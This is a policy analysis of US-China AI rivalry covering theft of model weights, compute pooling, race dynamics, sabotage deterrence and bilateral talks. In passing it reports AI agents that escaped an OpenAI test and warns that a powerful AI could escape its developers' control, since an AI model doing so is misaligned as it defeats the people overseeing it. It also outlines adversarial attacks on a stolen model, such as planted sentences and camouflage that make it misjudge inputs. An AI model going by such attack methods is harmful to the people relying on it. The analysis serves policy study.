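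Later notices show the PLA preparing to use several models at once. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives described a notice from May that named the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, which were all to run on an internal network with no internet access. The PLA wanted to use the models to write software and build AI agents, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber-espionage unit had visited the developer Zhipu several times, but the committees did not know what the visitors had discussed. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

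CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still win the most business, but newer suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry now do a substantial part of this work. Many PLA procurement requests, however, exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the start-ups most likely to have new ideas.

### What stolen weights would add

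Downloaded models already give the PLA most of the practical advantages of holding weights, such as private use and retraining on secret data, and downloading them carries no risk. A theft would mainly add the difference in quality between the stolen model and the best downloadable one.

In hacking, that difference is now large, though the lag is short. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched June's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, refused no requests, and cost about $42 per successful attack. But neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If that range was Zero Energy, as AISI's earlier description suggests, GPT-6 Astra completed on every attempt a network that the best model three months earlier could not. Astra's weights would give the PLA a hacking ability that no downloadable model has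 shown.

The PLA would need more hardware to use a 3-terabyte model. The sixteen H100s that its laboratory requested have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, and holding one copy of the model would take at least 38. That requirement is an obstacle for the small laboratories and field units that publish most of these requests, but not for a state.

A stolen model could also help China find weaknesses in American forces that use the same model. An outsider can test a model only by sending it questions, and the supplier may notice. Someone with the weights can run millions of tests in private and calculate which small changes to an input would alter the answer most. The PLA could look for a camouflage pattern that makes the model overlook a launcher. It could also look for a sentence that makes the model misjudge a report, then plant that sentence in documents it expects the Americans to collect.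 Finally, it could give the model the information American commanders would be likely to have in a crisis and see what the model recommends.

Such tricks might not work on the version the military uses. The Pentagon has its own tuned versions, adds its own data and combines models with other software and human checks. An attack designed for one version often works less well on another, and switching suppliers would make most of the thief's research useless. Using several models, as Michael wants, also means one theft exposes only part of the system.

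China has the same problem, because American agencies can download DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi without stealing anything and study them in the same way. The PLA's retraining offers some protection, but the agencies still start with copies of the original models.

### Is a lead of months decisive?

Some people who expect very advanced AI think a lead of a few months could settle a war. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI systems doing research at great speed could compress decades of military research into a few years. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and precision weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses. On this view, the leading country might disable its rival's defences, and perhaps the rival's nuclear forces, before the rival caught up.

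Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, by spreading it widely. Germany led the United States in much of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger industrial power. Ding argues that this happened because the United States trained more ordinary engineers and spread machine-based production through more industries. He and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in their article *Engines of Power*. They found that electricity changed warfare in many ways, but only after a long delay and with the support of a broad civilian industry.

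Ding's argument does not automatically favour either country. He has also argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, while Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul fear that the American military is the slower adopter. Their article, summarised in Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, contrasts China's quick experiments with an American procurement system that has long moved at a "glacial pace". But experimenting with a technology is not the same as adopting it, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, whereas American forces have used Maven in combat.

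A simple calculation helps to separate the two arguments. Suppose country A is *G* months ahead in models and takes *D*A months to put a new model into military use, while country B takes *D*B months. A's lead in the field is then

*F* = *G* − (*D*A − *D*B)

months. If both take three years, A still has a six-month lead, but it arrives three years late. Slow adoption eliminates the lead only if A is slower than B. The delays in this table are illustrative.

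| Use | A's lead in models | A's delay | B's delay | A's lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| Intelligence analysis | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| New autonomous weapon | 6 months | 48 months | 36 months | 6 months behind |

The hosting delays on GenAI.mil are long enough to reduce the military value of America's lead in models. If American models are seven months ahead and the Pentagon takes seven months to host one, while the PLA installs a new Chinese model immediately, the two forces will be using equally good models. The PLA's actual hosting time is unknown.

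The best reply to Ding is that AI could shorten the delays, which the calculation leaves out. Unlike electricity, a capable model can do some of the work of adopting it, such as writing software, preparing test plans and training staff. How much this helps depends on how much of the delay is office work. A three-year weapons programme might spend one year on design, software and paperwork and two on building, flight tests and exercises. Making the first part ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to about 25, which is still about four times as long as a six-month lead.

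Robots that could build factories and carry out tests without people would weaken this objection, but neither country has them on that scale. Until one does, a military with a six-month lead in models can use it immediately only in hacking, and within about a year in intelligence and planning. New weapons will take both sides years to field, so the lead gives at most a six-month head start on them. That could decide a war that began after one side had the weapons and before the other did, but a government could not plan on that timing.

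A short lead could do the most damage in hacking, because a model can attack thousands of networks before defenders repair them. Even there, the leading country would need to turn access into lasting military effects. Cutting off an army's communications for a week helps only if ships, aircraft and troops are ready to exploit it. The leading country would also have to be sure of disabling its rival's nuclear weapons, many of which sit in submarines or on mobile launchers and do not depend on ordinary networks. The public evidence for AI hacking comes from simulated corporate networks, so it gives little support for the idea that AI could disable those weapons.

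## Whether theft and seizure provoke a faster race

The time a state gains by stealing a model or pooling compute also depends on what its rival does next. A government that discovers a theft could speed up its own research, hide it better, take control of it, sabotage the thief or negotiate. It could combine these responses, as the United States does in *AI 2027*. A seizure of compute could provoke the same reactions and would be harder to hide than a theft.

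### What the victim might do

A theft is most likely to speed up development if the victim still has something the thief lacks. An American company with more compute than its Chinese rivals could rebuild its lead by moving chips from serving customers to research. Public embarrassment would add to the pressure. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. An intelligence service would avoid displaying a stolen model publicly, so a theft might cause less alarm than a public Chinese breakthrough.

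Tighter secrecy is almost certain, because a company can start on it the same day. It slows the company's own research and cuts off the thief's supply of new secrets. But secrecy leaves governments guessing about each other's progress, and a wrong guess can speed up a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had over 1,000.

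A theft would strengthen the case for state control by showing that a company could not protect its models alone. State control could speed research up or slow it down, since a merger adds compute but disrupts the work. Governments may not wait for a theft before stepping in. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that both governments were increasing their control over frontier AI even as they prepared to hold talks.

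A victim of theft can sabotage the thief's data centres only if it is confident who the thief is and can reach them. Sabotage would slow the thief, and the thief's retaliation would slow the victim too. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which each country adds chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while trying to deprive the other of them. It cites Iran's use of drones against data centres as a recent example of such deprivation. Its model has no numbers, so it can't show whether the added resources or the damage would have the larger effect.

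Negotiation becomes more attractive when neither country expects to regain a clear lead, or when both fear losing control of AI more than coming second. A theft could help by making the two sides equal, but it would also give the victim a reason to expect the other side to cheat on an agreement. An agreement would slow the race only if it limited development and each side could check that the other complied.

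### Why the fear of theft can slow a race

A lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Suppose a government would pay $60 billion for a lead it values at $100 billion. If it sees a 50% chance that theft will wipe out the lead, the expected value falls to $50 billion and the spending no longer makes sense. The government might instead buy better security, or more compute, which a thief can't copy. A rival that expects to steal the results of someone else's training runs also has less reason to pay for its own.

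This affects companies less than governments. An American company can keep selling its model at home after a foreign intelligence service has copied it.

A developer might also pause until its security improves, since nobody can steal a model it has not yet trained. In the earlier figures for late 2026, the leader works at speed 2 and is 16 months of ordinary progress ahead. A complete halt of six weeks would take about 2.8 of those months off its lead. The halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the whole lead by more than 17 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of security work, but delaying only the next training run would sacrifice less progress than stopping all research.

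### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. It works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

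A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens at

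*s* = Δ / *e*

or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would cut corners and overtake it.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the second team then steals the leader's model and draws level, each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both cut precautions until none are left, and disaster is certain. If the theft instead reduces the lead to 0.1, perhaps because the thief has less compute, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

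A theft would not reduce safety if the leader were far enough ahead. With enmity of 0.5, a leader whose advantage shrank from 1 to 0.6 would still take every precaution. Under the same formula, pooling compute reduces the risk if it widens the leader's advantage and increases it if it helps the second team catch up.

Spying can raise the risk even if nobody steals a model, because teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The risk is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. But with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is lower when each team knows both capabilities (67%) than when it knows only its own (78%).

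In the model, merging companies can also lower the risk. If all teams know one another's capabilities, six teams produce a risk of 86% and two teams a risk of 67%, given the same enmity and range of capabilities. But if merging the companies into two national projects raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise back to 83%. These percentages illustrate how incentives change rather than forecast the risk, and they rest on strong assumptions, including that taking precautions always slows a team down and that the team with the highest score always wins.

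### When a small lead does not settle the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the second of those assumptions. In their model, the first team wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores and *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small difference in score matters. Their equations give the following results for the earlier example, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5.

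| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Disaster risk before the theft | Disaster risk once the teams are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 28% | 60% |
| Infinite | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Two equal teams choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. When decisiveness is low, reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger. The theft then makes the race slightly safer, because the team that was behind no longer has a reason to take risks. When decisiveness is high, the theft makes the race much more dangerous.

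Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is usually safer when both sides' capabilities are public knowledge than when each side knows only its own. In the case they plot, this reverses once decisiveness exceeds 6. Their definition of public knowledge includes espionage so effective that nobody can keep secrets.

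The danger of a theft that brings the two countries level depends on how much a short lead is worth. It is greatest if a lead of a few months could decide a war. Militaries adopt new technology slowly, which suggests that a short lead would be less decisive for most weapons, though perhaps not for hacking.

Other studies disagree about whether it is safer for the trailing team to catch up or stay behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, which a theft would let it do. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research, a wider gap is more dangerous when enmity is high. A theft could then reduce the risk by making the laggard less desperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the danger comes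 from the trailing team, though its participants played a simplified game.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

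Under this doctrine, a state would disrupt a rival's AI project if it saw the rival getting close to AI powerful enough to dominate other states. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. If every state expected this response, none would gain by trying for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

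The proposal relies on the vulnerability of large data centres, which take years to build but which an attacker can shut down by damaging their electricity supply or cooling. It does not require governments to trust each other.

Dangerous projects are hard to detect, because a better algorithm produces nothing that a satellite can photograph and the work may look like ordinary commercial research. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are real attempts at dominance, and intelligence officers correctly flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Security that protects models from theft by the most capable states would also make it harder for rivals to see what a project was doing, which could weaken deterrence.

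Governments would also have trouble defining what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in many small steps, and each may seem too minor to justify an attack. A limit on training compute would be easier to define, but it could miss important advances that come from better algorithms.

Bombing a data centre could also lead to escalation, which is especially dangerous between nuclear powers. The state that was bombed might respond by attacking military bases, and a rival might doubt that anyone would risk a war over a training run. Secret cyberattacks are a more believable threat but may not do enough damage. In *AI 2027*, such attacks slow China's project without stopping it.

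Deterrence would work best against a project that was large, easy to see and concentrated in one place, such as a national data centre built with pooled compute. It would do little against stolen weights, because a thief could keep copies anywhere and destroying a data centre would not destroy them all.

### How a state project could alarm a rival

A government might take over AI companies mainly to protect them from spies. Its rival would see soldiers, secrecy and a huge concentration of chips, and could reasonably suspect a bid for dominance. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the related point that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

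Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply this reasoning to government projects in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the assumption that makes the race seem necessary also makes it extremely dangerous. Supporters of these projects usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the rival has an equally strong reason to stop the project, by force if necessary. An AI that powerful could also escape its developers' control or give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

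They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each most wants both to hold back but will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The discovery of a theft or the seizure of an entire industry's compute could easily push that estimate below 50%. If the state instead preferred racing alone to joint restraint, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

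The argument depends on leaders sharing this view of the dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A leader who put the risk at 1% might choose differently. A state project could also make an agreement easier to carry out, because a government can more easily pause its own project than restrain many private companies, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

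### Staying ahead or rejecting the race

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. It says Chinese companies stay near the frontier by using restricted American chips and distilling American models. If Washington stopped both, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Democracies would then have time to set rules for powerful AI before an authoritarian government could use it for repression or war. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is well ahead.

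*Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this argument. In its formula, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead allows more safety. But if a policy of holding China back doubled both the lead and the enmity, safety would not improve. The leader would also have to use its lead for precautions, and American companies that are only two months apart have little room to do so. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends.

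Critics of the race framing think it leads governments to give up safety for short-lived advantages. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that abolishes safeguards to go faster soon loses the lead it gained. He adds that clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI would give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

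Abiri's evidence includes a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Like other percentage gaps, this is weak evidence that the lag in months has shrunk. But even a steady seven-month lead is a poor reason to abandon safeguards, especially if a rival could steal the leading model. Anthropic's paper does not call for deregulation, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Both hold that competition can weaken safety, but Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead and Abiri wants to improve the rules.

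### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that the heads of other leading American AI companies soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for such pacing. Some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

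On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay will matter more if competitors follow, because one company can do little alone.

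Fudenberg and Koh examine when companies would do so without government pressure. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In a simple version, this risk is constant, and safety improves at half the maximum speed of AI development. In this version, a company's own progress raises its profits twice as much as equal progress by its rival lowers them.

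With those rates set at 2 and 1, the companies cannot sustain a slowdown if the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace each other, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer the best strategy, and pacing remains stable.

Unreleased models make this cooperation harder. If a company can hide a new model for six months and safety improves at half the maximum speed, the company can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high and companies cannot monitor each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

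In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep responding to each other, so early discovery discourages cheating. Spying that revealed a rival's progress could therefore support a slowdown. The same knowledge can increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, where rivals can't keep responding to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

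The two governments could also trade technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A theft could ruin such a deal by closing the gap or by giving the laggard what the leader had planned to offer. Better security could therefore help diplomacy as well as protect a lead.

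Supporters of a US-China agreement can point out that both countries would suffer if either lost control of a powerful AI. Even rivals have reason to avoid that, and the two countries could begin with limited measures that are easy to check. But current talks are far from limiting AI development.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

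Trump and Xi Jinping approved a continuing dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit later that week. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while China called it AI. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

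Bessent described the next steps on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not commit the governments to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. The public statements also contained no promise to refrain from stealing models or pooling compute.

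If AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test in July attacked a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake the attack for American sabotage. A quick explanation through an incident channel could still prevent retaliation. The channel would be much less useful after a real theft, because the thief would have good reason to deny it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
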